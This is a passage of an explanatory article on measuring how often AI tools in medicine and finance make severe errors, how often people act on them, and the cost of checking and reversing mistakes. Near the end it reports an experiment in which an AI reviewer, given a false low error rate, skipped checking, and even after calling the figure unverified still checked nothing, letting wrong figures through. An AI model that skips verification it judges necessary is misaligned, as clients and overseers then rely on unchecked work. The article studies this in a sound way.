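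Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating an upper bound as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using their average estimate gave 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious bound made the danger look smaller. An evaluator should likewise use the average estimate of p to calculate the expected cost in the net value formula. The upper bound is useful for exploring how bad things could be, but an approver who puts it into the formula may reject a tool that would have saved lives.

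### Silent running

Evaluators can also run a tool alongside the existing process without showing its output to the clinicians or loan officers, and later compare their decisions with the tool's. Nobody can act on the tool's errors, and the test uses the organization's actual cases, including patients with incomplete records. In the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, by contrast, the reviewing physicians saw the AI's answer, which may have influenced them.

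Silent running is safe but slow. A clinic with 400 renewals a day would need more than a year to collect 150,000 cases. When the tool and the staff disagree, someone also has to decide which was right. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss the errors that both made, which still count toward the tool's error rate.

A silent run, in which nobody sees or acts on the tool's output, cannot reveal some consequences of using the tool. If a lender refuses an applicant the tool would have approved, it cannot learn whether that applicant would have repaid the loan. A trading system that sends no orders does not move prices, so its simulated losses may be too small. A silent run also cannot show how the output would influence people's decisions, or what new kinds of customers a faster service might attract.

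### Related cases and new versions

The rule of three applies to independent cases. A tool that misreads an abbreviation may misread it in every note that contains it. In one of the errors in the Kenyan review, the tool expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". A thousand error-free notes from clinicians who never write FGC would provide no evidence about this error. Similarly, 10,000 trades on one calm afternoon are closer to one test of a trading system than to 10,000, because they all take place in the same calm market.

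Altered versions of one case also aren't independent, because they share most of their content. They are an easy way to test whether a change of wording, age or drug name triggers an error, but they add less information than new cases. If each case has m versions whose results have a correlation of ρ, then n versions in total provide about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent cases. The NOHARM benchmark has 100 cases with ten variants each. At a correlation of 0.5, those 1,000 variants would provide about as much information as 182 independent cases, and at a correlation of 1, only 100. Asking the same question 1,000 times measures how much the answers vary for a single case.

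Evidence about how often one version of a model makes severe errors only partly applies to the next version. The Kenyan safety review covered a tool that, in 2024, gave advice when a clinician pressed a button. By the 2025 trial, the tool produced recommendations automatically during the visit. The earlier evidence about patients and record-keeping still applied, but the evidence about the tool's errors applied only as far as the tool had stayed the same.

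Suppose an old version of a tool handled 150,000 cases without a severe error, and its replacement has handled 10,000 without one. The upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 53,000 if all the old cases count, 1 in 8,300 if each counts as a tenth of a new one, and 1 in 3,300 if none count. There is no formula for the right fraction. Correcting a spelling in the tool's menu might justify counting the old cases almost fully, while changing the underlying language model justifies counting them very little. Rerunning the old test cases helps, especially those that once caused failures, but the developer may have fixed only those cases and left similar ones broken.

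### Whether anyone would notice the error

A case counts as clean only if someone checked it for errors and would have recognized one. If reviewers catch half of all severe errors and find none in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate doubles from about 3/n to 6/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 50,000 takes about 300,000 apparently clean cases.

Physicians cannot read that many answers, so developers often use a second language model as a grader. It scores each answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should and should not contain. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores reflect dangerous mistakes. They copied AI answers to medical questions, inserted one error into each copy, and had the grader score the originals and the altered copies separately.

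Wrong doses were among the errors the graders missed most often. The original scored higher than the version with the wrong dose at a rate of 0.541 on the benchmark HealthBench, 0.512 on LiveMedBench and 0.500 on HealthBench Professional. These rates count a tie as half, so random guessing would give 0.5. On HealthBench Professional, 92.7% of the pairs received identical scores. Two clinicians reviewed each of nine dosage pairs, and both said every time that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

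For the grader to catch an error, the people who wrote the rubric would have had to anticipate it. A rubric for a question about chest pain will probably include sending the patient to hospital, so the HealthBench grader did much better, at 0.846, when an altered answer told someone with urgent symptoms to wait. But an answer can mention dozens of doses, and if the rubric doesn't list the right one, the answer may lose no points for a hundredfold overdose. A high score on a benchmark like this is therefore very weak evidence that a tool gets doses right.

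Farrow and colleagues also tried a grader that looks up each claim on the web. They tested it on 380 pairs of answers, each made up of an original and a version with an inserted error, that the rubrics had scored equally. The errors were of many kinds, and the grader flagged about 78% of them. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody had checked the originals for errors, so some of those flags may have been correct. The inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

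Even with a much lower false-alarm rate, most flags can be false when the error is rare. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, consider a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000. If the test wrongly flags one healthy baby in 13,000, only 4.9% of the babies it flags have the disorder. A grader that looks for a 1-in-50,000 error and wrongly flags 1% of good answers would raise about 500 false alarms for every real error. Reviewing 500 flagged answers is far easier than reviewing 50,000, but reviewers may stop reading carefully before they reach the real error.

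Planting known errors among ordinary outputs shows what share of them a grader or reviewer catches. The planted errors need to include severe ones, because a grader that catches 95% of invented citations may still miss most wrong doses.

### Reports without a number of uses

Some errors come to light after launch because a clinician or patient reports them. In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI. The network has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972. Healthcare workers can now report a suspected AI error even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

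The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also collects reports about medical devices, including those that use AI. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. Some AI tools are not legally medical devices, so these requirements do not cover them.

Neither system records how many times people used a tool without trouble. If one product has ten reports and another has two, the first may be more dangerous, or fifty times as many hospitals may use it. The FDA cautions that its reports alone cannot establish how often an event occurs. When it announced the expansion, ECRI said that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong output or how often that output reaches a patient.

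ECRI's survey had 124 respondents, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one percent had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% of all respondents reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures are shares of respondents, each of whom may have seen or heard about thousands of uses, so they cannot be used as error rates.

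Under-reporting makes the estimates too low by an unknown factor. If hospitals use a tool 200,000 times and the vendor receives four reports of serious injury, the reported rate is 1 in 50,000. If people report only one injury in ten, the true rate is 1 in 5,000. ECRI blames under-reporting on complicated reporting systems and on workplaces where staff do not feel safe speaking up, according to TechTarget (2026). People also cannot report an error they did not recognize, and 35% of the survey's respondents were unsure whether they had seen one. Omissions are especially easy to miss because a doctor may never connect a patient's stroke with a warning that the tool failed to give.

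The share of errors that people report can change too. A publicized death or a simpler reporting form will bring in more reports even if the tool is no more dangerous. ECRI's appeal for AI reports may well have that effect. A falling count can mean that staff have given up reporting.

Reports are much better at showing what can go wrong than how often it does. One confirmed case shows that an error is possible and gives other users something specific to look for. If a hazard report describes a note-taking tool that confuses two drug names, a hospital using the tool can search its notes for both names. The hospital also knows how many notes the tool has written, so it can calculate the tool's rate of this error.

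## Measuring how often people act on a wrong output

The number of severe errors that affect a patient or customer depends on how often the tool makes them and on influence (i), the chance that nobody catches an error in time. When a person makes or approves the decision, i could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has to be measured.

### Ways to measure influence

The simplest method is to have people record a decision, show them the tool's output, and let them decide again. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, did this with 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students, who diagnosed 21 photographs of children's eardrums. The participants then saw the same photographs again with what looked like an AI's diagnoses. The researchers had made these up, and three of them were wrong. Those three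 photographs produced 777 pairs of answers:

| Answer without AI | Right after wrong advice | Wrong after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right (322) | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong (455) | 44 | 411 |

Participants' final answers were wrong 585 times (75%). This rate is the best estimate of i for the net value formula, because B already includes all the harm from mistakes people would have made alone. It may be slightly too high, since a few participants may have chosen a different wrong diagnosis from the AI's. The fall in accuracy, from 41% to 25%, is a better measure of how much harm the advice added.

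Some people change their answers on a second look whatever the tool recommends. Here, 44 wrong answers became right even though the advice was wrong. A comparison group that saw the photographs twice without advice would have shown how many of the 174 changes for the worse had nothing to do with the AI.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's output can also reduce the influence the test is meant to measure. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. A test in which clinicians decide first may therefore underestimate how often they would act on a wrong output in a clinic where the AI's answer is already on the screen.

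Evaluators can avoid both problems by randomly assigning people to work with or without the tool, so that each person decides only once. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compares assisted and unassisted reviewers of default judgments, which are court rulings against people who never answered a lawsuit. The paper defines over-reliance as following a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right. The assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

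Severe errors are usually too rare in ordinary use for evaluators to measure how often people act on them. If a tool makes one in 50,000 uses, seeing 100 of them would take about five million uses. Evaluators can plant errors in test cases instead. If people act on half of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 40% to 60%. But errors are much more common in these tests than in practice, and people tend to miss rare targets. A pharmacist who sees a wrong dose in every other test case will probably catch a larger share of them than one who sees a wrong dose once a year.

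### Overrides and caught errors

Many organizations log how often staff override a tool, but an override rate doesn't measure influence, the share of wrong recommendations that staff act on. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and staff override 100, a rate of 10%. If they override 45 of the 50 wrong ones, influence is 10%. If they override at random, they will catch about five errors, and influence is about 90%.

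Overriding a tool's advice at random can be worse than having no tool. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) gives an example in which a tool is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, 60%. The user accepts half of the advice but cannot tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left and is right only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, so the user would do better to ignore the tool or accept all of its advice.

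If the user accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%, still below the tool's 70%. But a reviewer who lowers accuracy slightly may still be well worth having if they catch the fatal errors.

People also override recommendations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI's most profitable recommendation when an explanation revealed that it penalized non-White or female borrowers. That may be a good reason to override, but these overrides don't show that participants would notice a wrong default prediction.

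### Harmful advice in the Kenyan clinics

The Kenyan safety review, which covered a GPT-4o tool in 16 clinics, also provides a rare estimate of how often clinicians act on potentially harmful advice in ordinary care. Clinicians wrote their notes, asked the tool for advice and could then revise the notes, so Agweyu and colleagues could compare the two versions. Reviewers flagged potentially harmful advice in 115 of the 1,469 records (7.8%), 37 times as a major concern and 78 times as a minor one, though follow-up found no injuries. Clinicians appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. They therefore appeared to act on it in 67 of 115 cases, or 58% (95% confidence interval roughly 49% to 67%), and to adopt it fully in 22%.

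The tool also made some plans safer. Reviewers had found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' original notes, and the tool's advice reduced the risk in 118 of them. The abstract describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated, but the results section lists 67 as fully mitigated and 51 as partly mitigated. The main table combines the two groups.

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The way adoption was counted probably explains this gap. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of visits, and a later audit of the major concerns found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. A clinician who left those notes alone could be counted as adopting harmful advice, whereas adopting good advice usually meant editing something. The 58% probably overstates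 how often the tool changed a clinician's mind, because it includes errors that the clinician and the tool share.

Subtracting 67 from 118 shows whether the tool did more good than harm only if the errors it introduced were about as severe as those it prevented. Reviewers rated 137 of the 547 original concerns severe or life-threatening, but the published totals don't show how many of these were among the 118, or how many of the 67 adopted recommendations were major concerns. At the injury costs given earlier, preventing 118 minor injuries is worth about $3.5 million, while causing two severe ones costs $5.3 million. The review also had no comparison group, so some clinicians might have corrected their notes without the tool.

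### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan that tested for this bias. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

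The physicians given error-free advice chose the right leading diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. If these averages cover all six cases and the whole difference came from the three with wrong advice, accuracy on those three was about 37 points lower in the group given flawed advice. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger still, because only about 70% of participants consulted the tool, according to NEJM Clinician. Training did not prevent automation bias, but it may have reduced it, which the trial could not test without an untrained group.

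In some tasks, experienced people seem less likely to act on a wrong output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Of the 40 test suggestions, 12 were wrong, a far higher error rate than a real tool would have.

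In the Swedish eardrum study, by contrast, wrong advice lowered accuracy from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years' experience and from 35% to 17% among medical students. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the most experienced doctors were not misled, but those doctors' accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, compared with 18 for the students. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, includes 11 studies of whether clinicians' experience affects their actions. Four found that experts followed AI less often than novices did, and seven found no clear relationship, so a hospital shouldn't assume that senior staff will catch the errors.

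The way a tool presents its advice may matter more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, which included the model's own mistakes rather than planted ones. When the leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time after seeing a single answer, 30% after seeing step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% after seeing a ranked list of five possibilities. These rates are rough because each format was wrong on only four to seven cases, and not always the same ones, but they are still a good reason to repeat the measurement after a vendor redesigns the screen.

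A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers and the cancers that an AI had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers when they worked without the AI, but only 39% when they used it. Influence for these errors of omission was therefore about 61%, although the readers missed 29% of the same cancers without the AI.

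People can keep following a bad tool even when they see the results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 physicians 60 imaginary patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or weakly sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians saw each outcome immediately, yet they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. On average, each physician therefore left about ten more patients untreated in the second group of 30 than in the first, which meant about five fewer recoveries. Afterwards, the physicians still rated the drug as more effective for the first group. They had treated fewer patients with the unfavourable label, so they had also seen less of the evidence against it.

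### Lending and investment

There is little evidence from finance, where most of the available studies address other questions. In a comparable experiment, researchers would give loan officers, fraud analysts or investors recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the participants follow.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. This suggests that they had been accepting too many bad recommendations, but it doesn't give an estimate of i. *Second Opinions* uses data from the lender LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. The reviewers' changes to interest rates predicted defaults that the AI's own estimates did not, so human review can add information. But this result covers reviewed loans in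 general, not specifically those where the AI was badly wrong.

Investors' trust in an AI adviser may not protect them from bad advice. In the laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants trusted an adviser with an extroverted personality more than a conscientious one, even though the extroverted one gave worse advice. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a randomized trial that comes closer to measuring influence, since it tests when loan officers follow or ignore more and less accurate AI advice. Until there are more results of this kind, a bank has little evidence to use except tests with its own staff, and a rate from Kenyan clinics would be a poor substitute for those tests.

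### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

A reviewer can also miss an error without deferring to the tool at all, simply by making the same mistake. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose an audit that hospitals can run before using a model. Clinicians first diagnose a set of cases without AI. The hospital then gives the model the same information and scores both against an agreed answer. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

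| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases. Both are actually wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice as many.

The model makes 75 errors. If the clinicians' errors were independent of the model's, we would expect the clinicians to be wrong on about seven of those cases, but they are wrong on 15. So even clinicians who never deferred to the model could let through 20% of its errors, rather than 9.5%. Some of these errors might still be caught if the clinician and the model gave different wrong answers, so Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second, independent clinician.

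Errors overlap partly because some cases are hard for both people and AI. For instance, breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. Using a second AI as the reviewer may increase the overlap. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors were more similar to each other than to physicians' errors.

The audit needs many cases to show that errors are independent. Suppose a hospital will accept a model only if the confidence interval rules out shared errors being more than 1.2 times as common as independence predicts. At the error rates in the example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000. A smaller audit can still reveal a large overlap. Amoei and colleagues also advise setting a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm, since an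 acceptable average could hide a cluster of shared errors among the sickest patients.

The overlap can grow once the clinician and the model see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases. In it, a model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants a model to check its doctors' diagnoses should get the model's answer before showing it theirs.

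### Advice that replaces a test

Even correct advice can lead to worse decisions if it makes people stop gathering information. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives a theoretical example in which 10% of patients have a severe illness, 30% have a mild one, and 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful. Treating a patient is worth 3 points in the severe group, 1 in the mild group and −3 in the last group. Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests, and the resulting treatment decisions average 0.364 points per patient.

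An AI tool then identifies every severe case without error, and the doctor treats those patients immediately. Treating all the remaining patients would do more harm than good, and finding the mild cases among them no longer justifies testing, so the doctor treats none of them. The average value of the decisions falls to 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points, a drop of 17.6%, because patients with the mild illness now go untreated.

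The tool may still be worth using, because the tests had cost the equivalent of 0.244 points per patient. After subtracting that cost, the total rises from 0.120 to 0.300. But if the doctor bears the cost of testing and the patients suffer from missed treatment, the doctor gains while the patients are harmed. Chen, Lin and Huang also construct a case in which advice does harm overall, even after counting the saved effort. They prove that advice cannot lower the average quality of decisions in their model when there are only two possibilities, such as a disease being present or absent.

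The model assumes that people reason perfectly about probabilities, so it can show that this problem is possible but not how often it occurs. Counting only AI errors would miss the problem, because the tool in the model makes none. Chen, Lin and Huang suggest checking whether people order fewer follow-up tests or review fewer records after receiving advice. A drop would be a reason to examine what those tests and reviews used to find.

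### Ignoring correct advice

People also reject advice that would have helped, which lowers the tool's benefit. Physicians in the NOHARM study often did this. In Kenya, clinicians went ahead with a potentially harmful plan in 362 visits even though the tool had given helpful guidance. Some had lost confidence in the tool after it gave advice that didn't suit their clinics, such as recommending drugs they couldn't get.

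Participants in the Swedish study kept a wrong diagnosis in 746 of the 1,530 cases where the AI's diagnosis was right. These counts are approximate because they don't quite match the article's accuracy figures. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. They corrected an initial mistake after a correct suggestion in only 8%.

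Warning staff to distrust a tool can therefore backfire. Suppose a tool makes ten errors in 1,000 recommendations. A warning cuts the share of wrong recommendations that staff accept from 60% to 40%, but also cuts the share of correct ones from 90% to 80%. Staff now act on two fewer errors but reject 99 more correct recommendations. The warning is worthwhile if the two errors would have been fatal and staff would have decided most of the 99 cases correctly anyway, but harmful if the errors were minor and the rejected recommendations included alerts about dangerous drug interactions.

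A signal about the particular case may work better than a general warning. In the randomized trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light can only help when the rating models detect the error, so a hospital would need to test whether they detect the severe errors it most wants to catch.

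## The cost of checking outputs and undoing mistakes

Checking lowers influence, but it takes time that someone has to pay for. The net value formula includes the cost of that time in O, the cost of repairing an error before anyone acts on it as R, and the cost of reversing an error after someone has acted on it in L.

### When checking pays

Lijo models how much checking is worthwhile, with every cost in minutes of work. An AI draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, a checker who looks for V minutes finds it with probability

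1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error. With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and fifteen minutes finds 95%. An error the checker finds takes R minutes to repair. One that gets through takes c minutes to deal with, often somebody else's minutes. In the net value formula, q is p, c is L, and the share of errors that the checker misses is the influence.

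At first, each minute of checking finds about 1/κ of the errors, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Only a share q of drafts contain an error, so a minute of checking saves q × (c − R)/κ minutes on average. It is worth spending only if it saves more than one minute, which means

q > κ/(c − R)

Checking finds fewer errors in later minutes, so if the first minute isn't worthwhile, no later minute is either. With R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 5/590, the 0.85% mentioned earlier, which takes 352 clean audits to confirm.

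If the error can kill someone, and a death is valued at $10 million and the checker's time at $100 an hour, c is 100,000 hours, or 6 million minutes. The threshold falls to one fatal error in 1.2 million drafts, and it takes about 3.6 million clean audits to show that the rate is below it. A clinic with 400 renewals a day would need almost 25 years to do that many. Even if only 2% of patients could suffer the error and the clinic tested only them, it would need 72,000 clean cases. Here q includes only fatal errors, because applying the cost of a death to minor errors, such as misspelt names, would make almost any amount of checking look worthwhile.

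### Better models and over-trust

When the error rate is above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/threshold) minutes. The table uses the same example, with c set back to 600 minutes.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors missed | Errors that get through per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 85 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 85 |
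| 0.5% | None | 100% | 50 |

When a model's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, checkers spend more than 11 minutes less on each draft, but just as many errors get through because the checkers have less reason to check carefully. The work becomes safer only once the model is so good that checking stops. A hospital that wants patients to benefit sooner could keep the checking time fixed. At 12.3 minutes per draft, lowering the model's error rate from 10% to 2% would cut the errors that get through from 85 to 17.

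Making errors easier to find also helps. As long as checking is still worthwhile, halving κ halves the number of errors that get through. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of more than 2.5 million orders, found that clinicians placed fewer wrong-patient orders when the record showed the patient's photograph, and that this took no extra time.

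Checkers who trust a model too much work faster and let more errors through. If 10% of drafts are wrong but the checker believes only 1% are, the checker spends less than a minute on each draft instead of 12 and lets through about 850 errors per 10,000 drafts instead of 85. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but dealing with the extra errors turns the saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. The opposite mistake, believing that 10% are wrong when only 1% are, wastes 7 minutes per draft, so trusting a new tool too little is usually better than trusting it too much.

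The model assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that repaired drafts are sound. It also assumes that checkers decide in advance how long to look and try to minimize everyone's total time, including the time other people spend on missed errors. A pharmacist with a long queue may not do that. The model also treats κ as constant as errors become rarer. Since people tend to miss rare targets, κ may rise as a tool improves, and more errors would then get through than the table shows. When Lijo simulated other patterns of search, the number of errors that got through was no longer constant, but over-trust never made checking slower or more accurate.

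### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer received short briefs, each containing nine figures from companies' quarterly filings, and Lijo had inserted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up the figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

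When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up nothing or everything. The model predicts a gradual increase in checking. A full check caught every inserted error, so the experiment could not test whether the number of missed errors stays constant as drafts improve.

The test of over-trust gave a clearer result. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3% and it was actually 30%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no brief did. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but missed errors added 135. In another 40 reviews, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of these, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked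 nothing. A bank that uses one AI system to check another should therefore be wary of including a vendor's accuracy claims in the reviewer's instructions.

### The price at which the decision flips

This model requires a value for c, and people disagree about what a severe error costs. Lijo proposes reporting the break-even defect cost, the price per error at which a tool stops being worth using:

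Break-even defect cost = time saved per task / extra errors per task

Time saved and extra errors are both measured against the same work done without AI. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using only if an extra error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to deal with.

Lijo applies the formula to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who used GPT-4 after an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but they were right only 60.0% of the time instead of 84.5%. By the formula, the time saved makes up for the extra errors only if a wrong answer does less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work. A wrong answer that reached a client would probably do far more harm than that.

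The formula also works with costs in money. For example, the $20 tool stopped being worth using at a break-even cost of $3.75 million per death.

The number of extra errors is often the least certain part of this calculation. Suppose a renewal tool saves $5 of staff time per prescription. If the evidence is compatible with anything from zero to three extra deaths per million prescriptions, the break-even price could be anywhere above $1.7 million per death. The Kenyan trial could not establish whether AI raised or lowered the number of deaths and hospitalizations. An evaluator should therefore report the range of break-even prices as well as the best estimate.

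### Mistakes that can and cannot be undone

In April 2024, an ordinary operations error unrelated to AI led Citigroup to credit a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed it 90 minutes after the bank had processed the transaction, and the bank reversed it several hours later. No money left Citigroup, and the bank said other controls would have stopped it from leaving (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*).

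Citigroup had more trouble undoing a much smaller mistake in 2020, when it wired $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon instead of a $7.8 million interest payment. The money had already reached other firms' accounts, and a two-year legal battle followed.

The AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde made a mistake that nobody could reverse. Its developer, Nik Pash, had given it $50,000 in cryptocurrency and a social media account. In February 2026, a stranger asked it for about $320. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that a crash had wiped the bot's memory of some tokens it already held. The bot bought about $300 worth of the same token, mistook its whole balance for the new purchase and sent the stranger all 52 million tokens.

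Pash valued the tokens at about $450,000. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* gives $441,000, while Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, gives about $250,000. The recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth because there were too few buyers, so all three valuations probably overstate what Pash could have sold the tokens for. Pash also reports that trading fees from the publicity reduced the net loss, leaving the wallet with more than $300,000 by the end of the day, although the recipient still had the tokens.

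*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is undoing the mistake must already have the authority to do so without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Citigroup's ledger entry appears to have met all three. The Revlon payment and the token transfer did not, because outsiders had received the money and tokens.

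Waghmare and Sufi sort the actions of AI agents into five classes. The examples here apply those classes to finance and medicine.

| Class | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up a balance | Looking up a drug's side effects |
| Restorable | An entry between a bank's own ledgers | A wrong referral that the clinic deletes before sending it |
| Compensable at a known cost | A wrongly charged fee that the bank refunds | A wrong referral that costs the patient an afternoon |
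| Hard to recover | A payment that the recipient refuses to return | An overdose that doctors can treat in hospital |
| Irreversible | A token transfer to a stranger | An operation that removes a healthy kidney |

The same mistake can become harder to undo as time passes. A doctor can cancel a wrong dose before the pharmacy dispenses it, but once the patient has swallowed it, the outcome depends on the drug and how quickly treatment begins. After a mistaken operation, a surgeon may be able to repair some of the damage, but the second operation has risks of its own.

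An undo command doesn't guarantee that an action can be reversed. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file always erased edits that someone else had made since the save. In a hospital, restoring yesterday's medication list to remove an AI's mistake could also remove a drug that a doctor added this morning. AI developers have done little work on reversal. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that keep a memory between tasks, found a way to undo actions in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

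### Delays, limits and confirmation steps

An organization can reduce the loss from errors without changing the model. Suppose a bank's payment tool sends $1 million to the wrong firm once in 10,000 payments, and the money can't be recovered. The expected loss is $100 per payment. If the bank holds each payment for an hour and staff catch 70% of the errors, the expected loss falls to $30. If the tool can send at most $50,000 per payment, the expected loss falls to $5 even without the delay. The bank would also need to limit the daily total, in case the tool repeats the mistake.

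Limits are especially useful for retail investors, who may have nobody watching the tool. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reviewed five platforms that offer AI trading agents and found that all five leave the risk of bad investment decisions with the customer. Coinbase lets customers keep the agent's money in a separate account and cap the size of its trades. Robinhood requires a separate account and notifies the customer of each trade. A notification helps only if the customer can still limit the damage. A cap can prevent the loss, and one of $1,000 would have stopped Lobstar Wilde from giving away its whole balance in one transfer.

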